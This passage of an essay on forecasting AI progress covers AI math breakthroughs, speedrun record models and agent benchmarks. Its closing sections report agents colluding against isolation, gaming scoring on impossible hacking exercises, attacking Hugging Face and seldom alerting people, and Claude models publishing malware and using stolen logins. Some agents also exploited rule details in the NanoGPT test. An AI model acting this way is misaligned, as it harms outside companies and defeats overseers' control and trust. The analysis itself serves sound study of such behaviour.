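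The best human comparison comes from an early part of the same theorem. Georges Gonthier's team of fifteen spent about six years formalising the odd order theorem, whose original proof fills 255 pages. The agents were about 5,000 times faster, measured in pages of the original proof per day. This figure overstates their advantage, because Gonthier's team had to formalise a lot of basic algebra first, while the agents could use libraries that people had spent years building. But even if the figure is a hundred times too high, the agents were still 50 times faster.

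The formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem provides similar evidence. Kevin Buzzard's project to formalise it began in 2024 with five years of funding, and its initial goal was only to reduce the theorem to results known in the 1980s. In September 2026 Anthropic published a complete formal proof, which dozens of agents had written in 11 days under one researcher. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes how a team of 1,000 agents later reproduced the proof with more general tools and a shared database.

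These agents finish the same kind of job as a human team but may go about it differently, so a human team is a better guide to what a team of agents will finish than to how it will work. *Autonomous AI Agents Systematically Diverge From Human Preferences in Proof Formalization* (2026) compared the next step an agent took at each point in the stored histories of human projects with what people had actually done. The agents mostly responded to explicit markers of a missing proof. They changed large definitions less often than people did, and they worked more at the edges of a proof than in its densely connected middle. Filling marked gaps is most of the work in a project like Equational Theories, but reorganising a proof around a better definition is a different skill.

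### Hundreds of results in one day

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 mathematical problems. It withdrew three of them the next day over a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). About 45 per cent of the manuscripts came with proof code that a computer could check, according to the Xena Project.

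Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. It therefore made progress on about 9 per cent of them. The search of OpenBSD, by contrast, made many attempts on one system.

One of the results was a faster way to multiply whole numbers. The method taught in schools takes about n² steps for two n-digit numbers. Anatoly Karatsuba found a faster one in 1960, and others improved on it. David Harvey and Joris van der Hoeven reduced the number of steps to about n log n, which most experts believed was the best possible. *Mathematicians still don't know the fastest way to multiply numbers* (Murtagh, 2026) still described the question as open in July 2026, and three months later OpenAI's model produced a method faster than n log n.

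In *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm*, Harvey (2026) writes that most of the other surprising results in the release were expected to be true, but the multiplication result was not. Harvey concludes that an automated system can now solve hard mathematical problems far better than any human. After two weeks of hard work, Harvey understood only a small part of OpenAI's paper, although it builds directly on Harvey's own algorithm. Claude Fable 5.1 could answer detailed questions about the paper within minutes.

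Anthropic's Claude made a similar breakthrough on 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The textbook method takes about n² steps for a list of n numbers, and people had made only tiny improvements in decades of trying. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) presents Claude's algorithm, which takes n^1.9992 steps. The algorithm multiplies two tables of numbers but computes only the entries of the answer that the problem needs, whereas the usual methods compute every entry.

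In this case the best people had already come quite close. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried to adapt multiplication methods in this way, but they started from a different set of algebraic identities and failed. Claude started from an older identity by Arnold Schönhage, which turned out to have a suitable structure.

A large community had also done much of the work before Claude had its idea, whereas in prime gaps a large group joined only after the idea was known. For years, computer scientists had proved that a faster method for one problem would give faster methods for many others, mainly to argue that all of these problems were hard. When Claude found a faster method for one, those proofs immediately gave faster methods for the rest, including finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network.

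An earlier result suggests why AI can succeed where many experts have not. In 2026, GPT-5.4 Pro proved a 1966 conjecture by Erdős, Sárközy and Szemerédi about sets of whole numbers in which none divides another. Jared Lichtman, who had worked on the problem for years, said that everyone since a 1935 paper by Erdős had begun by translating such questions into probability. The model did not, and it found an approach that experts had missed because they started that way. Lichtman, Tao and others then used the method to prove several more conjectures. By contrast, Claude Mythos Preview's first response to AES repeated the experts' assumption that nothing easy was left to find.

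### The Big O Speedrun

The October breakthroughs started a race to improve on them. The website Big O Speedrun records the best result for each problem and labels that result as claimed, verified by a human, or verified in Lean. Its name refers to the notation for how an algorithm's running time grows. Anyone can submit an improvement, so the site resembles a speedrunning leaderboard and Polymath8's public table of records.

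OpenAI's first multiplication algorithm takes about n × (log n)^(1 − κ) steps, where κ (kappa) measures the saving over n log n. At first κ was 2⁻¹⁸², or about 1.6 × 10⁻⁵⁵. By 12 October, six days after the release, contributors had claimed 1.60 × 10⁻³, and a human had verified 1.52 × 10⁻³. *Conditional κ = 0.00300105 (+4.105e-5 over #4440)*, by a contributor called 1337isnot1337, later claimed nearly twice as much. 1337isnot1337 and the other contributors took the framework of OpenAI's proof as given and improved the numbers in it.

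Progress on 3SUM was also quick. The exponent had fallen from 1.9992 to 1.962 by 11 October, with a proof in Lean. *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication)* (Chan, Itakura and colleagues, 2026) put the record near 1.921 by 21 October.

| Problem | Before AI | First AI result | By 12 October | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integer multiplication (κ) | 0 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁵⁵ | 1.6 × 10⁻³ | 3.0 × 10⁻³ |
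| 3SUM (exponent of n) | 2 | 1.9992 | 1.962 | about 1.921 |

The two rows measure very different things. In 3SUM the saving applies to n itself, so it can become large. If we consider only the exponent, then for a list of a million numbers the first algorithm saves about 1 per cent of the steps, the one from 11 October about 41 per cent, and the one from 21 October about 66 per cent.

In multiplication the saving applies only to the logarithm of n, which grows slowly. For numbers a billion binary digits long, log n is about 30, so a κ of 0.003 reduces the work by about 1 per cent. To halve the work, log n would have to reach about 10¹⁰⁰. Just writing down how many digits such numbers had would take around 10¹⁰⁰ digits.

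Real running times also depend on overhead that these formulas leave out. Vitalik (2026), in *What AI math is like*, calls most of the new algorithms "galactic", meaning that their overhead is too large for them to be useful at any practical size. These records therefore show progress in theory rather than improvements to software.

The 10⁵²-fold rise in κ also overstates what the community achieved. The model probably did little to optimize its first value of 2⁻¹⁸², just as Zhang did little to improve on 70,000,000. Much of the rise came from removing that slack. Harvey thinks the exact value hardly matters, and that the large step was getting any fixed κ above zero. Earlier records had removed factors such as log log n, which grow more slowly than any positive power of log n. By that standard, OpenAI's first result was a far larger advance than all the progress since 1971, and the community's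 improvement was a refinement.

### How people and AI tightened the results

The new multiplication method begins like the old one, by splitting each number into blocks of digits and applying a fast Fourier transform, a standard procedure that allows the blocks to be multiplied separately. Vitalik explains that the model rearranged the transform so that a large part of it consists of many copies of a simpler one, the Walsh transform. A Walsh transform places 2ᵏ numbers at the corners of a k-dimensional cube and combines them along one direction at a time. The algorithm does slightly less work than if it processed each cube alone, because it adds and subtracts partly finished cubes from a large batch.

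That "slightly less" depends on many numerical choices, each of which contributors can try to improve. Dağlı, Dağlı and Dağlı (2026) describe a typical small step in *Bipartite Carrier Compression and Machine-Certified Bounds in Schönhage Trilinear Multiplication Tensors*. One version of the method needed 177,284,805 "wires", a measure of the work it has to do. They used a program that tried changes and kept those that helped, in 15 rounds for each of two parts of the design. For one part, the 15 rounds took about two hours of computing. The gain per round fell from eight units to two, then rose to twelve after one change made several others possible. Together the changes removed 0.2 per cent of the wires and raised κ for that version by a similar proportion, to 4.13 × 10⁻⁵.

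Their paper is dated 14 October. Other versions had already reached a κ more than thirty times as large by then, so the paper's result was a record only for its own design. The same thing happens in speedrunning when someone perfects a route that a faster one has already replaced.

It is hard to say how much of the later work AI did, because contributors often used pseudonyms and there seems to be no count of who used which tools. But AI clearly did a lot of it. Chan and colleagues describe one of the 3SUM solutions on Big O Speedrun as AI-generated and note that it came with no explanation by a human. Karingula and Lovett used "swarms of agents" to simplify Claude's 3SUM method and cut the explanation of its main step from about 18 pages to 7. The volume of work on multiplication also suggests automation. The record claimed on 12 October was number 569 in the project's running list, and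 1337isnot1337's was number 4,441.

The Big O Speedrun therefore shows what people and AI do together after a breakthrough, and isn't a clean example of what a human crowd does without AI. Polymath8 is a better baseline for people with older software. The distinction matters to anyone who uses past tightening of bounds to forecast future tightening.

People still contributed ideas. Chan and colleagues found another way to solve 3SUM that avoids matrix multiplication and takes about five pages to explain. It also led to faster algorithms for versions of the problem with any larger odd number of terms. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had left that question open because Claude's approach did not seem to extend to it. Other mathematicians concentrated on making the AI's work understandable to people. Three weeks after OpenAI released its new method for multiplying matrices, Shpilka (2026) explained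 it in *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*.

### The next new idea also came from AI

Matrix multiplication is also the problem on which the community made no progress. OpenAI had lowered the exponent from about 2.371 to 2.25, and Big O Speedrun listed no improvement after that. On 24 November, OpenAI released a proof that the exponent is exactly 9/4, which means no further improvement was possible (Maier, 2026, *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*). When a record stops improving, a forecaster can't tell from the record alone whether people have run out of ideas or reached the limit.

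Progress on the fast Fourier transform followed the opposite pattern. The transform normally needs about n log n operations. OpenAI's first improvement lowered the exponent of log n by 10⁻¹³, and by 11 October the community had increased the reduction to 1.02 × 10⁻³. Also on 24 November, OpenAI proved that the exponent can fall from 1 to one half and no further. This reduction was about 490 times the community's October record and came from a different idea. *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* (Maier, 2026) reports that a blogger rebuilt and rechecked the formal proof within a day.

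Maynard's idea surpassed Polymath8's work in much the same way, about six months after Zhang's announcement. In the Fourier transform case, the second idea came seven weeks after the first, and AI supplied both.

Someone who knew only the human collaborations would have predicted part of this. Polymath8 showed that a crowd can improve a first result enormously within weeks, with most of the gain coming early, and that a new idea can then make much of that work obsolete. The Equational Theories Project and the Busy Beaver Challenge showed that strangers' work is much easier to accept once a computer can check it. By October 2026, computer checking was important enough that a 3SUM record could stand even though no one had written a readable explanation.

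The same person would have had no reason to expect hundreds of first breakthroughs, mostly from single prompts. First breakthroughs are rare in the human record and seldom come from crowds, so large collaborations provide almost no information about how often an AI will produce them. The results also differ in how far beyond human ability they were. Two experts had tried a similar approach to 3SUM, and a well-organised group might have found the right identity, so Claude's result could count as mildly superhuman. On multiplication, most of the experts believed there was nothing to find, and a larger team of them would probably have believed the same.

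## Predicting the pace of improvement from past records

Erdil and Sevilla (2023), in *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, looked for a regular pattern in how video game speedrunning records improve, then tested whether AI benchmarks follow it too. They used speedruns because these are all measured by time, and a popular game can have more than fifty successive records. AI benchmarks were hard to study directly because they use many different kinds of score, and even the most popular ones had only about 15 improvements each.

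### A power law for speedruns

Erdil and Sevilla started with the 100 most popular games on speedrun.com, a site where players log their runs. They kept every category (a game together with a set of rules) that had at least 50 records by October 2022. This left 25 categories and 1,731 records.

They found that improvements shrink in a regular way as records accumulate. If R_t is the time of the t-th record in a category, the model is

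ln ln(R_t / R_{t+1}) = α + β × ln t + ε

When the saving is small, ln(R_t / R_{t+1}) is close to the fraction of time saved. The parameter α sets the size of the first improvement, β sets how quickly later ones shrink, and ε is random variation that follows a bell curve. Without ε, the saving is proportional to t^β, which is a power law.

Each category has its own α and β, but Erdil and Sevilla assume that these values come from a bell curve shared by all the categories. Statisticians call this a random-effects model. It is useful when a category has only a few records, because the other categories then supply most of the information about what to expect.

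Suppose a game's 20th record is ten minutes. Across the first 50 records of all the categories, the average α was −2.484 and the average β was −0.934. The typical next improvement is then:

- −2.484 − 0.934 × ln 20 = −5.28
- e^−5.28 = 0.0051, or about 0.5 per cent
- 0.5 per cent of ten minutes is about 3 seconds

The same calculation gives 8 per cent after the first record and 0.2 per cent after the 50th. The uncertainty is large because ε has a standard deviation of about 1.07, so 95 per cent of improvements should fall within a factor of eight of the typical one. For the ten-minute record, the next player could save from 0.4 to 24 seconds.

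The model's long-run predictions are even less certain. If β is below −1, the improvements shrink so fast that the record levels off above zero. If β is −1 or higher, the record eventually falls towards zero, which is impossible for a real game. When Erdil and Sevilla used only the first ten records in each category, the average β was −1.297, which implies that a typical record will never fall below 64 per cent of the first one. The fit to 50 records implies no limit. A forecaster can use this model to predict the next few records but not the best possible time.

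### Testing it against a forecast of no change

The simplest forecast is that the record will not improve, and it is hard to beat because most improvements are tiny. Erdil and Sevilla fitted their model to the first ten records in each category and used it to predict the size of the 1,481 improvements that followed. They compared its predictions with the no-change forecast, the same power law fitted to each game separately, and a moving average of recent improvements.

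| Forecast | Average error | Error with large misses weighted more |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.768% | 3.332% |
| Moving average | 0.678% | 3.319% |
| Power law, each game separately | 0.615% | 3.221% |
| Power law, random effects | 0.591% | 3.203% |

The random-effects model reduced the average error by 23 per cent compared with predicting no change. On the measure that gives more weight to large misses, it reduced the error by only 4 per cent, because a few big improvements dominate that measure and none of the methods predicted them. The model's advantage over predicting no change was statistically significant (p < 0.00001), but its advantage over the moving average was not. Both of these methods had more information than the model, because they could use every record up to the one they were predicting.

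These tests measure only how well the size of an improvement is predicted, given that one happens. To predict the record on a given date, Erdil and Sevilla added a simple model of the time between records. Eight weeks ahead, the combined method had an error of 3.17 per cent, compared with 3.99 per cent for predicting no change, again on the measure that emphasises large misses.

The times between records also provide evidence about how speedrunners improve. If players relied on best-of-n alone and made attempts at a constant rate, each record would be harder to beat than the last, and the wait would grow about 2.7-fold every time. In the data, the waits stayed about the same or grew slowly. Erdil and Sevilla doubt that exponential growth in the number of attempts explains much of this, since one could fit almost any record curve by freely choosing the growth rate. It seems more likely that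 players build on one another's routes, as the makers of tool-assisted runs do.

A few games also had sudden breaks, in which slow progress became much faster, but there were too few breaks for Erdil and Sevilla to model. This is a serious gap for anyone using the method to forecast AI, because forecasters often want to predict when a new idea will restart progress.

### From games to machine-learning benchmarks

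Erdil and Sevilla then applied the model to benchmark results up to November 2021 from Papers with Code, a website that tracked the best published scores. They converted each score to an error rate, p, and then to log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). On this scale, cutting errors from 50 to 27 per cent counts as one unit of progress, and so does cutting them from 10 to 4 per cent.

They fitted the model to 254 benchmarks, leaving out the last improvement in each, and then predicted that improvement. The average error was 10.6 per cent, compared with 16.9 per cent for predicting no change. A model in which improvements shrink exponentially did almost as well (10.8 per cent), so they could not tell from such short series which kind of decline was right.

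The average β was −0.573, so improvements in machine learning shrank much more slowly than those in speedrunning. Erdil and Sevilla inferred that most benchmarks were still far from the best achievable score, and that sudden large gains were unlikely but possible. The random variation was about as large as in speedrunning, enough that roughly one improvement in fifty should be more than seven times the typical size.

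### Two tests from 2025 and 2026

This forecast dates from 2023 and was based on even older benchmarks. One check on it is FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark run by Epoch AI, where Erdil and Sevilla did their work. The best score on its hardest level, Tier 4, was about 5 per cent when it launched in July 2025, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). In September 2026, Latent Space reported a score of 97.6 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (rounded to 98 in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*). Epoch AI had revised the problems in between, so the two scores aren't perfectly comparable, but no plausible revision would account for such a large rise.

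The error rate on FrontierMath fell from 95 to 2.4 per cent in fourteen months, which is 6.65 units on the log-odds scale. With the average values for machine learning, a benchmark would need about 140 successive records to improve that much. If its improvements were larger than those on 98 per cent of other benchmarks, it would need about 22. Fourteen months is long enough for 22 records but hardly for 140, so the improvement was exceptionally fast but does not clearly contradict the model.

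Erdil and Sevilla predicted only the size of each improvement on benchmarks, not its date, so their model doesn't cover the speed in months. They judged that benchmarks had plenty of room to improve, which fits what happened. They also suspected that most benchmarks have a minimum error rate above zero and that progress would slow near it. On Tier 4, any such minimum must be very low.

Matrix multiplication fits much worse. Alman, Duan and colleagues lowered the exponent to 2.371339 in 2024, and by October 2026 it was 2.371177. OpenAI then lowered it to 2.25 in a single step, about 750 times as large as the improvement between those dates. If the random variation were the same as in speedrunning, the chance of a jump this large would be less than one in 100,000, even allowing for the possibility that the earlier improvement was unusually small.

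Erdil and Sevilla never fitted their model to mathematical bounds, so this does not refute their paper, but it does show how badly a forecast can go wrong if someone applies the model to such bounds anyway. The earlier records all came from people refining related methods. Their small, regular improvements indicated how much further those methods could improve the record, but gave no information about a different method. The model also can't represent a record that stops improving completely, as this one has at 2.25.

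### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun applies the speedrun format to AI research. Contestants use eight Nvidia H100 chips to train a small language model with 124 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The winner reaches a fixed standard of text prediction in the least time. Anyone can rerun the winning program, but results vary randomly, so checking a small improvement takes many runs.

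*How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, an account by one of the contributors, begins with a program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that took 45 minutes in 2024. By January 2025 other people had cut this to about 3 minutes. The time then barely fell until July, and a reader of the account wrote that the record had seemed to be at its limit. Three months later it was 2 minutes 20 seconds.

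Several separate changes ended the plateau. Starting every training example at the beginning of a document saved about 3 seconds, and gradually increasing how much earlier text the model could use saved about 4. Changing the number of certain minor settings from 64 to 56 or 72 saved another 1.5 seconds, though nobody fully understood why. The contributor who made most of these changes did not work in AI and had been studying language models for only six months, in their spare time.

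The record has continued to fall. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, counted 77 records by 36 contributors up to March 2026, when the record was 86 seconds. A month later there were 82 records and the total improvement was about 33-fold, which puts the time at roughly 82 seconds. This is less than half the time at which the record plateaued in early 2025, so that plateau was not a limit.

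METR also classified the records by where their ideas came from. Only one of the first 20 was a new invention, a training method called Muon that developers later used in much larger models. Most of the others applied techniques that were already published. A third of the later records were inventions. The early part of the curve therefore mostly reflects how fast people could copy existing research into one program, and is weak evidence of how fast they could discover anything new.

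The later records don't follow the speedrunning power law. Between the 19th record and the 82nd, the average percentage improvement stayed about the same. If the records had followed the power law with the average β for video games, it would have shrunk by a factor of almost four.

In July, METR (2026) estimated that a 1 per cent improvement took about 16 hours of work, or $2,500, and that this amount had been stable since early 2025. It based this on interviews with two of the most productive contributors and an AI's estimates of hours from the submitted code. The total for all 82 records was about 1,650 hours, less than a typical full-time working year.

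These figures are rough and probably too low, because they leave out published research that contributors drew on and much of the time people spent thinking and talking about ideas. One of the two contributors had spent about 500 hours just thinking and talking about ideas. METR also doubts that improvements will keep taking the same amount of work as the record falls further. Even so, hours of work are a better basis for a forecast than dates or record numbers, because they account for changes in how many people are trying.

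### AI agents that beat the human record

AI agents have also competed, with seemingly contradictory results. They beat the best human record in one test but recovered less than a tenth of the progress people had made in another.

Prime Intellect, an AI company, reports the more impressive result in *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026). It used a separate competition called the optimizer track, where contestants may change only the rule that adjusts the model's parameters during training and a few related settings. The score is the number of training steps, however long each one takes. The standard method needed 3,500 steps, and the best public record when the test began was 3,225, according to the company's *Autonomous Speedrunning Experiment*.

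Two agents, Codex with GPT-5.5 and Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7, worked for about two weeks. They trained the small model roughly 10,000 times, using about 14,000 chip-hours. Claude reached 2,930 steps and Codex 2,950, while the human record by then was 2,990.

The agents could read people's submissions throughout and relied on them heavily. Shortly before the end, people had overtaken the agents. Bakouch (2026) explains in *the era of (auto) research* that the company then restarted the agents with all the human records from the previous few weeks and asked them to improve on those. Contra-Muon, a method that a human contestant had published, became central to both agents' final entries. The agents themselves improved on the human record by 60 steps, or 2 per cent.

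The agents made progress mainly by tuning settings, combining known methods and removing parts that no longer helped. In a separate round, Prime Intellect required every idea to be new, and neither agent improved on the baseline. People also intervened about 100 times. Many interventions were only progress checks, but some mattered, such as telling the agents to keep going after they had beaten 3,500 steps.

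### Agents that had to find the improvements themselves

Intology, another AI company, gave agents a harder task in its NanoGPT-Bench. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* says that each agent had about 2.7 days on eight H100 chips and no internet access, and that its score was the share of five months of human progress it recovered. The agents recovered 9.3 per cent.

The two scores measure different things. Prime Intellect's agents had to add a little to the latest human work, whereas Intology's had to rediscover months of that work without seeing it. An agent good at recombining other people's ideas could do well on the first task and badly on the second. Prime Intellect's agents also had occasional human help and about 27 times as many chip-hours as one Intology run.

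A later test by Prime Intellect helps to separate these explanations. In August 2026 it reported 153 runs by 18 models on the optimizer track, this time without internet access. The models started from a tuned version of the standard method that took 3,290 steps, and the best human submission took 2,600. GPT-5.5 had reached 2,950 steps in May, when it could read human submissions, but in this test it reached only 3,234. That closed 8 per cent of the gap to the best human submission, close to Intology's result. The comparison isn't exact, because this run lasted only about a day, but it suggests that access to human ideas accounted for much of the success in May.

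Newer models did far better under the same restriction. Claude Opus 5 closed 54 per cent of the gap in about three days, and Claude Fable 5 closed 82 per cent in just under nine days. A low score for one generation of agents can therefore go out of date within months. However, these results were the best of several attempts, and two runs by the same model typically differed by about 54 steps after a day.

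None of the runs produced a fundamentally new method. Most models found similar ideas, and the best ones stood out by testing them more carefully. They repeated borderline experiments and retried rejected ideas after changing other parts of the program. Fable 5 tried pairs of changes that were harmful separately but helpful together, and one late test of this kind saved 31 steps.

METR started agents near the front of the main speedrun, at the 78th record, and gave six models up to $10,000 each for computing and their own running costs. Claude Opus 4.8 made the program about 1.5 per cent faster, and GPT-5.5 about 1 per cent. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared when METR repeated the measurements.

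METR compares agents with people using an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which both achieve the same improvement. Agents are the better buy only below that budget. The horizon was about $3,300 for Opus 4.8 and $2,300 for GPT-5.5, but it depends heavily on the cost of human work. If people needed $10,000 for each 1 per cent of improvement instead of $2,500, the horizon for Opus 4.8 would rise to $14,400.

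The speedrun's maintainer would have accepted the changes that produced about 60 per cent of Opus 4.8's gain and half of GPT-5.5's. The other changes exploited details of the finishing rule or were otherwise too fragile. Most of the acceptable changes were small adjustments to settings, but GPT-5.5 also found a faster way to load data, which the maintainer called the "coolest one" of the batch.

| Test | Human work the agents could see | Resources | Best result |
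|---|---|---|---|
| Prime Intellect, May | All submissions, including new ones | 14,000 chip-hours for two agents | 2% fewer steps than the human record |
| Intology | Starting program only | About 520 chip-hours per run | 9.3% of five months' progress |
| METR, July | Program from the 78th record | Up to $10,000 per run | About 1.5% faster |
| Prime Intellect, August | Starting program only | Up to about 1,700 chip-hours per run | 82% of the gap to the human record |

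Tests that start from an old program have another weakness, because a model may have learned later improvements from its training data. METR found signs of this when it started agents from the 12th record. Starting from the latest record avoids much of the problem, but the agents can make only small gains, which are hard to distinguish from random variation.

To estimate how much AI will speed up improvements to a record, a forecaster should start from the latest human work and compare costs, as METR did. The share of past progress that an agent can recover on its own better indicates what it could do on a problem where people haven't yet supplied the ideas.

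### Nine agents and two researchers

The speedrun tests compare agents with what a community of volunteers had achieved. In *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic compared agents directly with its own researchers on a problem in AI safety. The problem is how to train a strong model when the only teacher is a weaker one, much as people may someday have to supervise AI that knows more than they do.

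Each method's score was the share of a performance gap that it recovered. A score of 0 meant the strong model did no better than its weak teacher, and 1 meant it did as well as if it had learned from correct answers. Two researchers spent seven days improving four methods from earlier work and reached 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five more days. They started from different suggestions, shared their findings on a forum and could submit methods for scoring as they went. They reached 0.97 at a cost of about $18,000.

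The agents worked for about 800 hours in total. If the two researchers worked eight hours a day, they spent about 112 hours, so the agents worked about seven times as long. The study shows what a team of agents can do for $18,000, but it doesn't show that one agent is better than one researcher. At $150 an hour, the rate METR used for the speedrun, $18,000 would pay for 120 hours of human work, which is close to what the researchers spent. On this task, then, the agents achieved much more for a similar cost.

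The improvement carried over to some tasks better than others. The agents' best method scored 0.94 on a new set of mathematics problems but 0.47 on programming, still twice the researchers' original score. When Anthropic tried the method in its normal training process for Claude Sonnet 4, it found no statistically significant improvement. The agents had searched for whatever worked best on particular small models and data. A forecaster who used 0.97 to measure progress on the wider problem would have expected far too much.

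## Checking whether a team's motives and restraints carry over

A forecaster can learn from a record how well a team did, but not what its members refused to do along the way. A speedrunner who slips Mario through a wall to save a frame could save far more time by editing the game or faking the video, but other speedrunners would reject the run. Someone who only watches Mario slip through the wall could think the player would do anything to save a frame.

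Speedrunners set these limits themselves, and the same act can be normal in one category and cheating in another. Makers of tool-assisted runs slow the game down openly. Rock Paper Shotgun's *Top-ranked Trackmania players cheated by slowing down their games* describes people who did this secretly and presented the results as live play, until two fellow players exposed them. Many makers of tool-assisted runs seem to care about more than holding the record. Karnofsky describes them as happy to do something 0.1 per cent better than anyone before, knowing that someone else may take their place the following week.

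Security researchers at Pwn2Own attack only the products the organisers have chosen, and they report the flaws they find so that the makers can fix them. NSO Group's spyware shows that skill alone doesn't produce this restraint. Many mathematicians have a different restraint, which is that they don't consider a problem finished until people understand the answer. Some of them wrote explanations of AI's new algorithms in October 2026, although this didn't improve the records.

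People in these communities can also object, leave or report what they see. So a team that searches ruthlessly within its rules is usually still a restrained optimizer, and much of the restraint comes from the people around it. A forecaster who expects an AI to behave like such a team has to check whether anything similar would restrain the AI.

### A record that stood for fifteen years

In January 2009 Maciej Maselewski, who plays as Groobo, submitted a run of the role-playing game Diablo that took 3 minutes 12 seconds. The run was segmented, meaning the player may save the game, replay a section until it goes well and join the best sections together. The record site Speed Demos Archive checked it the following month. Cecil's *Analysis of Groobo's Diablo WR Speedrun* reports that the checkers mostly discussed the picture quality and raised no concerns. Fewer people attempted the game afterwards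 because the time was so hard to match.

A player called Funkmastermp kept trying for years without similar luck and came to doubt the record. In January 2024 Funkmastermp asked Allan Cecil, who leads a community that makes tool-assisted runs, to help make one for Diablo. They planned their route from Maselewski's video and found that parts of the video were inconsistent with each other.

Diablo generates its dungeon from the date and time when the player starts a new game and keeps it for the whole playthrough, so replaying a section can't change the layout. In the video, the stairs down were only three to seven tiles from the entrance on each of the first nine levels. Cecil's team wrote software that rebuilt the dungeon for all of the roughly 2.2 billion possible starting seconds, and also for dates that the game doesn't accept. None of these dungeons had that sequence of levels.

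The team traced most of the levels to at least 13 separate playthroughs, which Maselewski had started between 22 and 24 December 2008. The monsters' positions on one level were possible only if the computer's clock read the year 2056 or 2074. The title screen came from a 2001 version of the game, but the menu after it came from the original version. A ring vanished from the character's inventory and later reappeared.

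Cecil's team also recreated the final fight with the same equipment and the same random numbers. The monsters behaved as they did in the video for 1.5 seconds, then began to act differently. The two fights matched only when the team raised the damage of the character's fireballs from 38–91 points to 78–129. A character would have to reach about level 26 to do that much damage, and Maselewski's seemed to be at level 12.

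Maselewski denied breaking any rules and said he had always presented the run as segmented and spliced. Cecil's team accepted that he might not have meant harm, but PC Gamer's *Diablo speedrun sleuths proved its 15-year world record was fake* points out that splicing doesn't explain the impossible dungeon. In September 2024 Speed Demos Archive removed all of Maselewski's Diablo runs and offered to restore them if he could provide something concrete in his defence. When Cecil wrote, Guinness World Records still listed Maselewski's time. In an earlier case, Guinness withdrew its title for the longest-standing videogame record after the scorekeeping organisation Twin Galaxies banned the player who held it.

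The community's checks worked, but they took fifteen years. The original checkers had only a video, whereas a spliced tool-assisted run would fail as soon as someone replayed its inputs. The Diablo evidence emerged because the video stayed public and other players had a reason to try to reproduce what it showed. A forecaster can't use cases like this to estimate how common cheating is, since nobody can count the cheats who haven't been caught.

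### Agents that attacked a real company

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated with one another, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack.

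OpenAI had given each agent a hacking exercise that required it to break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve secret data. The exercise designers estimated that 30 to 40 per cent of the programs could not be broken into through the specified flaw. Agents with impossible exercises looked for other ways to get a passing score. They soon worked out how to obtain the secret data without using the flaw, but they expected the scoring system to read their records and disqualify them.

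METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 gave this as one of their reasons, and 21 mentioned helping other agents. The agents were worried that OpenAI's scoring would check how they had obtained the data, but it did not, so they could simply have submitted the data.

METR also attributes the behaviour partly to the test conditions. Impossible exercises encouraged agents to search widely for ways to cheat, and tens of thousands of agents ran at once, some for several days. METR did not investigate how training led to the behaviour, though one researcher said the agents had learned in training to collaborate in certain cases.

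In many ways the agents resembled a human team. Some coordinated the work and others specialised. They had conventions for putting a task on hold or vetoing a plan. Some ruined their own chance of passing to get information for the rest. But most of these conventions protected the project rather than anyone outside it. Of 533 agents that had been in contact with the group for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90 per cent took part. Many had recognised in their written reasoning that Hugging Face was off limits, and one continued because "task impossible, peers doing it".

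There were exceptions. One agent decided the activity was malicious and stayed out of it. Another avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines but kept using stolen access. A third asked the group whether it could email a researcher to request some data, and complied when another agent vetoed this as manipulation. No agent alerted a person, and in about 1,300 records METR found only three to six agents that had considered it. A few raised their concerns with the other agents instead.

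The 90 per cent figure describes agents that had already joined an unauthorised group, a small minority of those OpenAI was running. It does not show how often the same models would attack a company in other circumstances. METR also had to use AI to read most of the material, and it chose GPT-5.6 Sol, although about 5 per cent of the agents involved were instances of that model. METR found that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose record it was reading, so the account may be too charitable.

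### Claude models acting alone

Anthropic's models also broke into real companies' systems in 2026, but each acted without other agents. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed three such incidents, which it had found by reviewing 141,006 test runs. In September it assessed these in detail and added a fourth. In every case the model was told it had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left it connected. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) distinguishes these from an incident at the UK's AI Security Institute, whose testers had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access.

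Anthropic changed its explanation of the incidents between July and September. At first it regarded them as closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly written that everything they could reach was part of a simulation. After further tests, Anthropic decided that it had relied too heavily on what the models said they believed. It now attributes their behaviour to recklessness in pursuing the task and to biased reasoning, in which they interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on.

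In the most serious incident, Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database. Anthropic reran the model from several points in the record, altering the evidence that the systems were real. Stronger evidence made the model more likely to mention possible harm but hardly changed what it did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same evidence without the preceding work were much more likely to recognise a real system. Apparently the model's commitment to the task affected how it read the evidence, and people deep in a project can make the same mistake.

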